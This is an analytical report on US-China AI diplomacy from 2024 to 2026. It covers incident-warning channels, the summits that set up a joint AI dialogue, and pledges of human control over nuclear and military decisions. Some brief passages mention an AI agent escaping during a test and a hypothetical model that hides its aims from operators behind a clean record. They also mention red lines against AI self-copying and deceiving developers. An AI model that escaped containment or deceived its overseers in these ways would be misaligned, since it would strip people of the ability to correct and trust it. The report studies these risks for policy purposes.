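Freeman and McFarland attribute this partly to Chinese leaders' belief that a reliable crisis line would make American operations near China safer and so encourage more of them. Chinese strategists also see crises as chances to show resolve. Junior officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

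But the defense telephone link did work in the fall of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the presidential election, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reassured his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland point out that this time the Chinese wanted to hear from Washington because they thought an American attack might be imminent.

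An American warning about an American model would resemble the 2020 call more than the call about the balloon, because Beijing would receive information about a threat to its own systems without having to explain itself. A Chinese warning about a Chinese model is less likely to arrive promptly, because officials would have to admit a failure to a rival, probably after asking their leaders for permission. The channel may therefore work much better for American warnings than for Chinese ones.

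Chinese officials answered American test calls on the military hotline but were reluctant to use it for anything substantive, according to the report in Setopati. Regular tests would not overcome that reluctance. Elmgren and Koh want the new channel to carry regular non-emergency exchanges too. Reports on minor incidents would test both the equipment and officials' willingness to disclose slightly embarrassing information.

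### False warnings

The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among American officials and specialists that China could use crisis lines to deceive. Governments have deceived rivals through private channels before. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer whom the Kennedys used as a contact, assured them that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. An attacker could use an AI channel to excuse a deliberate break-in to a rival's network by reporting it as an accident.

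How much a rival's report of an accident should reassure a government depends on how often attackers would send false reports. Suppose a government discovers an intrusion and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it was deliberate. An honest rival would report 90 percent of its accidents, while an attacker would send a false report 30 percent of the time. If a report arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to 25 percent. If none arrives, it rises to about 88 percent. If attackers sent false reports as often as honest rivals reported accidents, the reports would be worthless, and the chance would stay at 50 percent whether or not one arrived.

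The governments can discourage lying by requiring details that the victim can use. An intruder who wants to stay in a network cannot hand over a complete list of the accounts and entry points it controls, because the victim would close them. A list that turned out to be incomplete would count against the sender. This works best against espionage, because a saboteur who has already shut down a power station loses little by revealing how.

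The example also shows that silence becomes more suspicious once a channel exists. This suspicion is useful if governments report most accidents, but dangerous if they often fail to hear about them.

### Companies that learn late

If American companies discovered only half of their accidents in time, an honest government would report 45 percent of them instead of 90 percent. In the same example, a report would lower the receiver's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only to 40 percent, and silence would raise it only to 56 percent. A receiver that understood this would learn little from a report or from silence, but one that still expected Washington to know about every accident would be far too suspicious of silence.

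Al-Sayed thinks the Cold War model is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. Elmgren and Koh agree that weak domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they would start now because building a full reporting system may take too long. Their case is stronger for incidents that companies already disclose, because a channel could pass these on faster. Al-Sayed's objection still stands for incidents that nobody has noticed, since a channel does not help with those.

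U.S. rules for reporting AI incidents are still uneven. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Both laws send reports to state authorities, which would not run a channel to Beijing. The federal government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, distinguishes informal information sharing from incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority. A channel to Beijing needs formal incident reports that go to CAISI or another federal office.

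Xiao, of Tsinghua University, sees the same gap in China and the United States between the companies and researchers who understand frontier models and the officials who have authority in a crisis. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. The Chinese government can more easily force a company to report an incident, but its officials may then wait for the leadership before telling Washington. American officials could probably send a warning sooner, but may not hear of the incident in time. Washington would therefore need to require companies to report incidents, while Beijing would need to give its contact point advance authority to send the first message.

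## American and Chinese talks on AI since 2024

The first attempt by the United States and China to hold official talks on AI ended after one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. The second led to the incident channel of September 2026. Between the two attempts, trade negotiators took over the subject from diplomats and technology advisers, and a new American model gave both governments a specific danger to discuss.

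### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from several technology and planning agencies.

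The Americans wanted to compare how the two governments judge and manage the risks of advanced AI, and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. The Chinese wanted to discuss those controls. The governments issued no joint statement. According to the White House, American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions and supported the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI.

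When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing that August, the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they never held it. With an American election approaching, Chinese officials had reason to wait for the next president. China had already suspended nuclear arms control talks in July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither government had much reason to return after Geneva either, since the Americans would not discuss what the Chinese most wanted to change. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but outside the AI talks.

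The next official talks on AI took place 28 months after the Geneva meeting. At the rate of progress assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, a model that needed 13,000 chips then would have needed about 1,000 by September 2026. An agreement on compute reached in 2024 would therefore have needed revision before the two governments met again.

### The Beijing summit and Claude Mythos

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Chinese companies and agencies use much of the software in which Mythos had found weaknesses, but Anthropic named no Chinese companies among its early-access partners. Chinese officials therefore had to expect that Americans could find holes in Chinese networks before Chinese engineers did. American officials had to expect that a Chinese developer would match Mythos and publish the weights, which criminals could use against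 American hospitals or banks.

Neither government could easily relieve the other of these fears. But criminals with a model like Mythos would threaten both countries, and officials could discuss that threat without conceding anything about their own spying. The evidence that Mythos put AI on the leaders' agenda is circumstantial. It consists of the timing and the subjects officials chose afterward, mostly rogue agents, hackers and model testing.

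Little about AI from the Beijing summit became public. On July 24, after Trump mentioned that the leaders would discuss AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" they had reached on it, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). The spokesperson did not describe the consensus, a term that in Chinese diplomacy can mean anything from a detailed agreement to a shared wish to keep talking.

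### New York and Washington, September 2026

On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They talked mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and closing sentence. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round.

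Bessent gave more detail on American television. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report by Hong Kong's now Finance, the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line. Bessent hoped to start work on protocols so that both governments would share a view of the main risks. He named runaway agents and non-state actors as examples. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the intrusion at Hugging Face and said that laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked.

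Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the state dinner, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xi told his hosts that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. A few weeks before the visit, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also scaled back development.

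Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts quoted in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### One dialogue with two names

According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The relevant sentences in the two announcements are almost identical, apart from the name and a small difference over the date of the next exchange. Officials evidently negotiated the wording but left each government to choose its own name for the dialogue.

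Chinese officials have not used Trump's term in public. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the technology AI throughout, and Xinhua did the same two months later in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. A Hong Kong broadcaster reporting a speech by Bessent put the Chinese words for "super intelligence" in quotation marks.

Trump chose the name because he dislikes the word "artificial". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, so a dialogue under that name could seem to concern only future systems. Officials can avoid this confusion by listing the models and tests they want to discuss. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University had a similar problem in their unofficial talks because the two sides used the same terms differently, so they published a glossary in 2024.

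Under both texts, the talks are to cover risks and benefits, so each government can emphasize what it wants. Bessent has spoken mostly about risks. Chinese officials have called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). If the agenda includes benefits, Chinese negotiators can reasonably ask about access to chips, which the Americans refused to discuss in Geneva.

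Xi and Trump have also adopted the phrase "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which is much broader than "strategic stability" in arms control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the relationship requires respect for each country's sovereignty, political system and core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). For Beijing, those interests include Taiwan. A Chinese commitment to "strategic stability" is therefore not evidence that Beijing has accepted any limit on AI or nuclear weapons.

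### Bessent's speech and Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said at the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

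At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, and listed technology among the fields in which China wanted to cooperate more, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Two days later, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

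Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on overseas data centers took effect. Xi asked for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement.

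It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently count the New York meeting as the first, and they may count whatever their officials discussed in Shenzhen as the second. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks mentions a session, its participants or a document. On November 24, a column on the website of the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next exchange as set for November. The dialogue's known results are therefore the agreements to hold it and to create an incident channel, and a plan to exchange testing practices. Trump and Xi have another chance to add to these at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

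### Why Washington talks

American officials say they can talk with China because American companies lead in AI. In their view, a government in the lead can exchange warnings and testing methods without fear of locking in a disadvantage. AsiaOne reported that after Shenzhen, Bessent also told CNBC that the lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

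Washington rejects a negotiated slowdown for the same reason. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Bessent's remark that laboratories can slow down whenever they like is consistent with this, because it leaves the pace to each company. But Amodei's announcement shows why companies may find it hard to slow down for long on their own. A company that fears its Chinese competitors needs some assurance about them, which only the two governments could negotiate.

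If Washington talks because it is ahead, Chinese officials have to wonder whether it will keep its promises once its lead shrinks. They also have a reason to postpone any limit until Chinese models catch up and they can bargain as equals. They may not expect to wait long, since the gap between American and Chinese models is roughly four to eight months. Simple exchanges of information are less exposed to these problems than limits are, because each government gets something from every exchange and can stop if the other does.

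### What Beijing wants and suspects

Chinese officials want to be recognized as equals in writing the rules for AI. Wang told American visitors on October 23 that the two countries should guard against risks and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Chinese government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and it prefers the United Nations as the main forum. Developing countries, many of which use Chinese open-weight models, have more influence there than in bilateral talks.

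Chinese analysts suspect that American guardrails are meant to preserve the American lead. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, for example, would restrict Chinese developers most. Tests designed by American laboratories could become a requirement for entering foreign markets. The United States is also restricting the chips that Chinese companies need while it asks for cooperation on safety. Bessent made the connection himself when, in the same interview, he praised the agreement on human control, the American lead and the new limits on remote access to chips.

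The suspicion is reasonable for any rule that would slow the country that is behind, but it is a weaker objection to the exchange Bessent proposed. Testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so export controls do not prevent Chinese institutes from taking part. Chinese networks would also benefit if Chinese developers found dangerous hacking abilities in a model before releasing it. Linking safety to chips may still be a sensible negotiating tactic, because Beijing has few other ways to win concessions from Washington in return for cooperation.

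But American concessions on chips may now matter less to China. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy under license, because they were trying to build their own. If so, Washington would have to offer more advanced chips or looser rules on overseas data centers to get much in return. Instead, days after the Shenzhen meeting, it put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, according to a headline in Caixin.

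State newspapers and official summaries show what Beijing wants foreigners and its own citizens to hear, but they are weaker evidence of how worried Chinese leaders are. Xi has repeated the phrase about human control at both recent summits. According to Guangming Online, Wang said after the Washington summit that the leaders had agreed to prevent "misuse and abuse" of AI. The Chinese statements cover both people misusing AI and the technology itself escaping control, without ranking them.

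### Who negotiates

The Asia Society's July 2026 analysis found a gap between technical knowledge and authority in both capitals, and the talks fit that finding. In Geneva, American technology officials met a Chinese diplomat. In New York, both delegations were led by people with political authority who usually worked on tariffs.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the talks | Treasury, with the trade representative | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with the commerce ministry |
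| Speaks on global rules | White House science office | Foreign ministry |
| Tests frontier models | CAISI and the NSA | Technical institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Can restrict models or chips | Commerce Department | Internet regulator, commerce ministry and state planning agency |

Trade officials have some advantages. They meet often, have direct access to their presidents, and have kept talking through serious disputes. Bessent has unusual influence over chip policy because the Treasury helped write the November rule on overseas data centers, which Beijing objects to. His influence could help the two sides reach a bargain, since he can discuss both AI and chip policy, but it could also confirm the suspicion that the two are a single issue.

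The arrangement also ties the AI dialogue to the trade talks. The leaders left decisions on tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce to the Miami summit. If those negotiations fail, the AI dialogue could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. Such reasons probably also helped end the Geneva process.

Political negotiators can also make technical mistakes. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, Henry Kissinger negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while Gerard Smith led the official American delegation. In May 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on a framework that Smith learned about only afterward. Kissinger had left it unclear whether a missile freeze would cover submarine-launched missiles, and the Americans later had to bargain to include them. But the private talks also broke a deadlock between the official delegations.

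The two groups could divide the work. Bessent and He Lifeng could settle what each government is willing to discuss, and testers from CAISI and its Chinese counterparts could then meet without needing new permission for every question. The Asia Society's findings suggest that the second step is harder. CAISI cannot make commitments for the NSA, and no Chinese institute can make them for the security ministries, so each government would have to give its testers written instructions on what they may disclose.

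### Competing agendas

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion, held a few weeks before Shenzhen, about how to run the talks. Brookings scholars favor a modest technical exchange. Officials and testers might compare how they measure a model's hacking ability, for example, or what they do when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Starting small requires little trust between the two governments, but testers might exchange only what they have already published.

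Even a modest exchange has to separate methods from results. A government can explain that it gives a model a copy of a company's network and measures how far the model gets, without revealing which weaknesses it found. But the best test questions are sensitive too, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon indicates which steps are hardest for an amateur. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also train a model to pass. The governments would probably have to begin with hacking, where they can build artificial networks for the tests and discard them afterward.

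The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, would make loss of control the main subject of the talks. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues unintended goals and its operators cannot stop it. Neither government gains if the other loses control of a powerful model, so their interests overlap more here than in most other areas. The incidents of 2026, such as the OpenAI agent that escaped during a test, also give officials real cases to discuss. But the most serious form of the danger involves automated AI research, about which companies reveal very little. Officials might easily agree that humans must stay in control but be unable to discuss the evidence.

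In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should instead next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri notes that an idea now adopted as American policy is an obstacle. However, both governments already check some models before release, and they could compare these checks without first agreeing to make them mandatory.

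Scientists have gone further in unofficial talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for red lines that governments could verify.

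These talks show that leading Chinese and American scientists can agree on the dangers, but not that their governments would. Models like Mythos, and the Moonshot model that Britain's AISI found comparable, have probably come close to the line on cyberattacks, and neither government has treated this as a reason to stop. Agreement among scientists is still useful because it gives officials a draft that experts from both countries have already accepted.

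The agendas differ in what would count as failure:

| Agenda | What its supporters can expect | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent's dialogue | Shared testing practices and fewer misunderstandings | Leaders meet again, but testers never do |
| Modest technical exchange | A few methods that both governments use | Each side presents only published material |
| Loss of control | Agreement on warning signs and on how to respond | A general pledge without any test for it |
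| Duties before release | Comparable checks on the most capable models | Checks that developers in one country can ignore |
| Scientists' red lines | Prohibitions that both governments adopt | A model crosses a line and nothing happens |

Most analysts ABC News interviewed expected little substantial cooperation soon. Sarah Kreps, one of the scholars behind the earlier collection on the AI race, told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The modest exchange is the agenda that best fits that judgment, but it would also do the least to address the fear of a decisive lead, since a government can share its tests and still race.

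### Wider forums

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to negotiate while it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a text on disclosure could extend their incident channel to countries such as Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach months late. But the G20 works by consensus, so the American or Chinese government could weaken the text. Britain persuaded both countries to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, but in 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which China signed.

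The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. It scheduled meetings of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All member states can take part, but the dialogue cannot make binding rules. China supports it, while American officials reject global governance of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the panel's appointment. But the heads of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI risks on September 23, 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington.

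## Human control of nuclear and military decisions

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed on only one restraint on their use of AI, which is that people should control the gravest military decisions. In 2024 both governments said this about nuclear weapons. In 2026, according to the American side, the two presidents extended it to other major military operations.

### The pledges in Lima and Shenzhen

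Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on November 16, 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) includes the same words in a list of common understandings. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) is more explicit, adding "instead of AI" after "human control".

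The two presidents signed nothing in Lima. The pledge consists of two matching readouts, the summaries that each government published after the meeting, so either government can abandon it without notice. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks in the months beforehand.

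The presidents also agreed in Lima to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. The American readout and the Chinese spokesperson's overview include this commitment. The main Chinese summary, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear pledge but omits this one, so Beijing apparently gave the nuclear pledge more weight.

The evidence for the 2026 understanding is weaker. It rests on Bessent's interview with CNBC, carried by AsiaOne, in which his wording shifted. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that a human had to be involved before either side launched a major operation. The first version would cover a ship's computer choosing which incoming drone to shoot down, while the last would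 cover only the start of a campaign and leave out thousands of later decisions.

No Chinese account confirms any of the three versions. Xinhua reports only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. It had also reported Wang Yi using almost the same phrase in October, so the call was not a concession made at the meeting. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which may give officials a chance to put the understanding in writing.

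### From sensor to order

A decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a long process. Satellites and radars pick up signals, and software checks whether they come from missiles. Officers assess the warning and pass it on, staff prepare options, and a leader chooses one. Communications crews send the order and launch crews carry it out. Engineers could add AI at any of these steps, and at each one "human control" could mean three different jobs.

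A person can decide by weighing the evidence and choosing among several options, approve or reject a single recommendation, or watch a system act on its own and stop it if something looks wrong. Military writers usually call the first two arrangements "human in the loop" and the last "human on the loop".

Faster attacks push armed forces from having people approve each shot toward having them step in only to stop the system. Suppose an air-defense crew detects a missile 40 seconds before it hits, and an interceptor needs ten seconds to reach it. The crew has 30 seconds to decide. If six missiles arrive together, it has five seconds for each, which is too short to examine anything, so the crew will probably let the system fire and watch for mistakes.

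Stopping a weapon also requires a working connection to it. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have begun to use drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch once the pilot has picked a target. If the link is lost during that stretch, nobody can call off the attack.

Bessent's phrase, that a human being is "involved", fits all three jobs. The Lima wording is stricter about who decides but does not cover the information behind the decision. A president who ordered a launch because of a false warning written by a language model would still comply with it. The United States, Britain and France closed this gap on paper in a 2022 statement to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

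Information is also where AI is arriving fastest. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and command systems of all its services. The plan has three stages: "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly in the middle stage, where software sorts and analyzes incoming data so that commanders can decide sooner. One of the plan's five lines of work is to connect nuclear command and communications to the same system.

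### When approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some with only their instruments. Students without the aid noticed 97 percent of the events they were supposed to catch. Those with the aid caught only 59 percent of the events that it failed to point out. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, although they had been told that the instruments contradicting it were fully reliable.

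Expertise helps people judge when to trust AI, but the improvement is not steady. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. Giving officers a short course on a new system could therefore lead them to trust it too much.

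Both studies used volunteers with nothing at stake. There is less evidence from military operations, but it supports the same conclusion. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had little time to decide and had learned to trust the software, fired and killed both airmen. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was a man. The report relied on unnamed officers, and the Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

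Human review can lose much of its protective value without any change in the rules if officers approve warnings without studying them. Suppose a warning system raises 100 false alarms, and an officer who studies an alarm recognizes it as false 90 percent of the time. If the officer studies all of them, ten get through. If the officer studies one in five and approves the rest unread, 82 get through. In both cases, the records would list a human approval for every warning that went forward.

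The best-known officer who did not accept a machine's judgment is Stanislav Petrov, Fujimoto and Benz's main example. In September 1983 Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when its computers reported five American missiles, one after another. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles and that ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov could judge the warning because he had separate evidence and a reason to doubt the system, both of which an officer who sees only a model's summary of the same data lacks.

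People also make fatal mistakes when their equipment gives them correct information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system showed the plane climbing, but officers under stress believed it was diving toward them. Human control does not guarantee a good decision, but it helps most if the person has time and an independent source of information, and if nobody will punish them for saying no.

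Procedures can cover some of this. Officers could record their own judgment before they see the software's, or two teams could work from different sensors. Supervisors could insert known false alarms into routine work to measure how many the officers catch, as airport security agencies do with images of fake weapons. Fujimoto and Benz raise a harder problem. A model that had learned to hide its aims during training might show its operators a flawless record of security checks while basing its advice on something else. They present this as a hypothetical scenario, not as something observed in a command system, but independent evidence would be the main defense against it too.

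### What other nuclear powers have declared

Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control of nuclear use, some more specifically than others. The American, British and French promise of 2022 covers all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, gives the decision to the president, and India's, published in 2003, gives it to the civilian political leadership. Neither doctrine addresses AI. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy on who would launch them.

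A formal human role in a nuclear launch decision can amount to little, as a system Russia inherited from the Soviet Union shows. The Soviets built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in the 1980s so that they could retaliate if an attack killed their leaders. By most accounts, once the leadership had switched it on in a crisis, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow. If it detected both, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a bunker. They still made the final decision, but with almost no information except what the system supplied.

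North Korea has gone furthest in the other direction. A law it adopted in 2022 requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to software. Either way, Pyongyang wants its enemies to believe that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent a nuclear strike, and a promise of careful human judgment would weaken that threat.

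### What an unverifiable pledge can do

Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with a problem that inspectors solved under the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried different warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the casing. Experts from both countries could agree on what the readings meant. No comparable measurement exists for human control. A government could show inspectors a command system that waits for an officer's approval, then change one setting after they left. Even a genuine log of approvals would prove only that somebody pressed a button. No nuclear power will let a rival study the system that carries its launch orders, because that would show the rival how to block them.

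Some outward signs of human control are easier to see. Observers can watch exercises to see whether crews wait for orders, and they can read leaked training manuals. A weapon without a radio receiver cannot receive an order to stop after launch. But these signs are more useful for assessing drones and missiles than for assessing what happens inside a headquarters.

The nuclear pledge is partly self-enforcing, because a leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up the most important power of the office. Fujimoto and Benz add that each country has reason to want its enemy's officers to stay in control too. Even if it doesn't trust those officers, it can still prefer them to a machine that pursues military goals without human feeling.

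This protection is much weaker in conventional war. A commander whose drones wait for human permission may lose to one whose drones do not, so each has a reason to drop the human check once the other might do so. Fujimoto and Benz expect commanders to hand over authority to AI gradually, because refusing the faster system will look irresponsible. The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers the decisions where a pledge would be most useful and governments will be most tempted to break it.

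Pledges can still shape military rules and purchases. Rules that accompanied Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred American agencies from using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions, and the defense law Congress passed that December included a statement of policy calling for human action in carrying out such decisions. An engineer or officer told to connect a model directly to a launch system can then cite a written rule instead of a personal moral objection. That would matter more in a bureaucracy that punishes disobedience, though a Chinese officer probably couldn't safely cite a sentence in a summit readout.

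Governments can also quote a pledge against a state that departs from it. On January 3, 2022, Russia joined the four other nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine, and Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a special alert. Other governments cited the declaration against Moscow for the rest of the year. The declaration did not prevent the invasion or the nuclear threats, but it meant they did more diplomatic damage to Russia. Beijing or Washington could use the Lima pledge in the same way if the other announced an automated launch system, but this would be much harder if the automation stayed secret.

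### Practice in the two armed forces

Both armed forces are meanwhile building weapons that need fewer human decisions. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programs, and a memo of November 30, 2026, sets a target of October 1, 2027, for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The memo, issued ten days after Bessent's interview, is consistent with it as long as "major military actions" means something larger than what a group of drones does after a commander has sent it out.

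American policy has never required a person to approve every strike. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. For some weapons, senior officials must review the design before development starts and review it again before troops receive the weapon. Much of the human judgment therefore happens months or years before an attack.

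The People's Liberation Army calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones, and the state arms maker Norinco has presented a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models to drive itself on support missions. Because the Chinese government chooses what buyers and rivals see at parades and arms fairs, these displays are poor evidence of how much autonomy Chinese commanders would give the machines.

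In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include having no human control at any point in a mission and no way to end an attack once it has begun. A weapon that an operator could stop mid-attack would fall outside that description, so China could support such a ban without giving up anything it is known to be building.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

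Governments have tried to establish wider rules through voluntary declarations and a treaty. The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Under it, armed forces should review the legality of new systems, test them, keep the ability to switch them off, and train the people who approve their use to resist automation bias. The first version also contained the sentence about human control of nuclear decisions, but the United States removed it before the final text of November 2023. The declaration therefore omits the one point that China later accepted in Lima.

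The Hague meeting was also the first of three summits on responsible military AI. China supported its general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint that did include nuclear decisions, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Support from the major powers has shrunk as the texts have become more specific.

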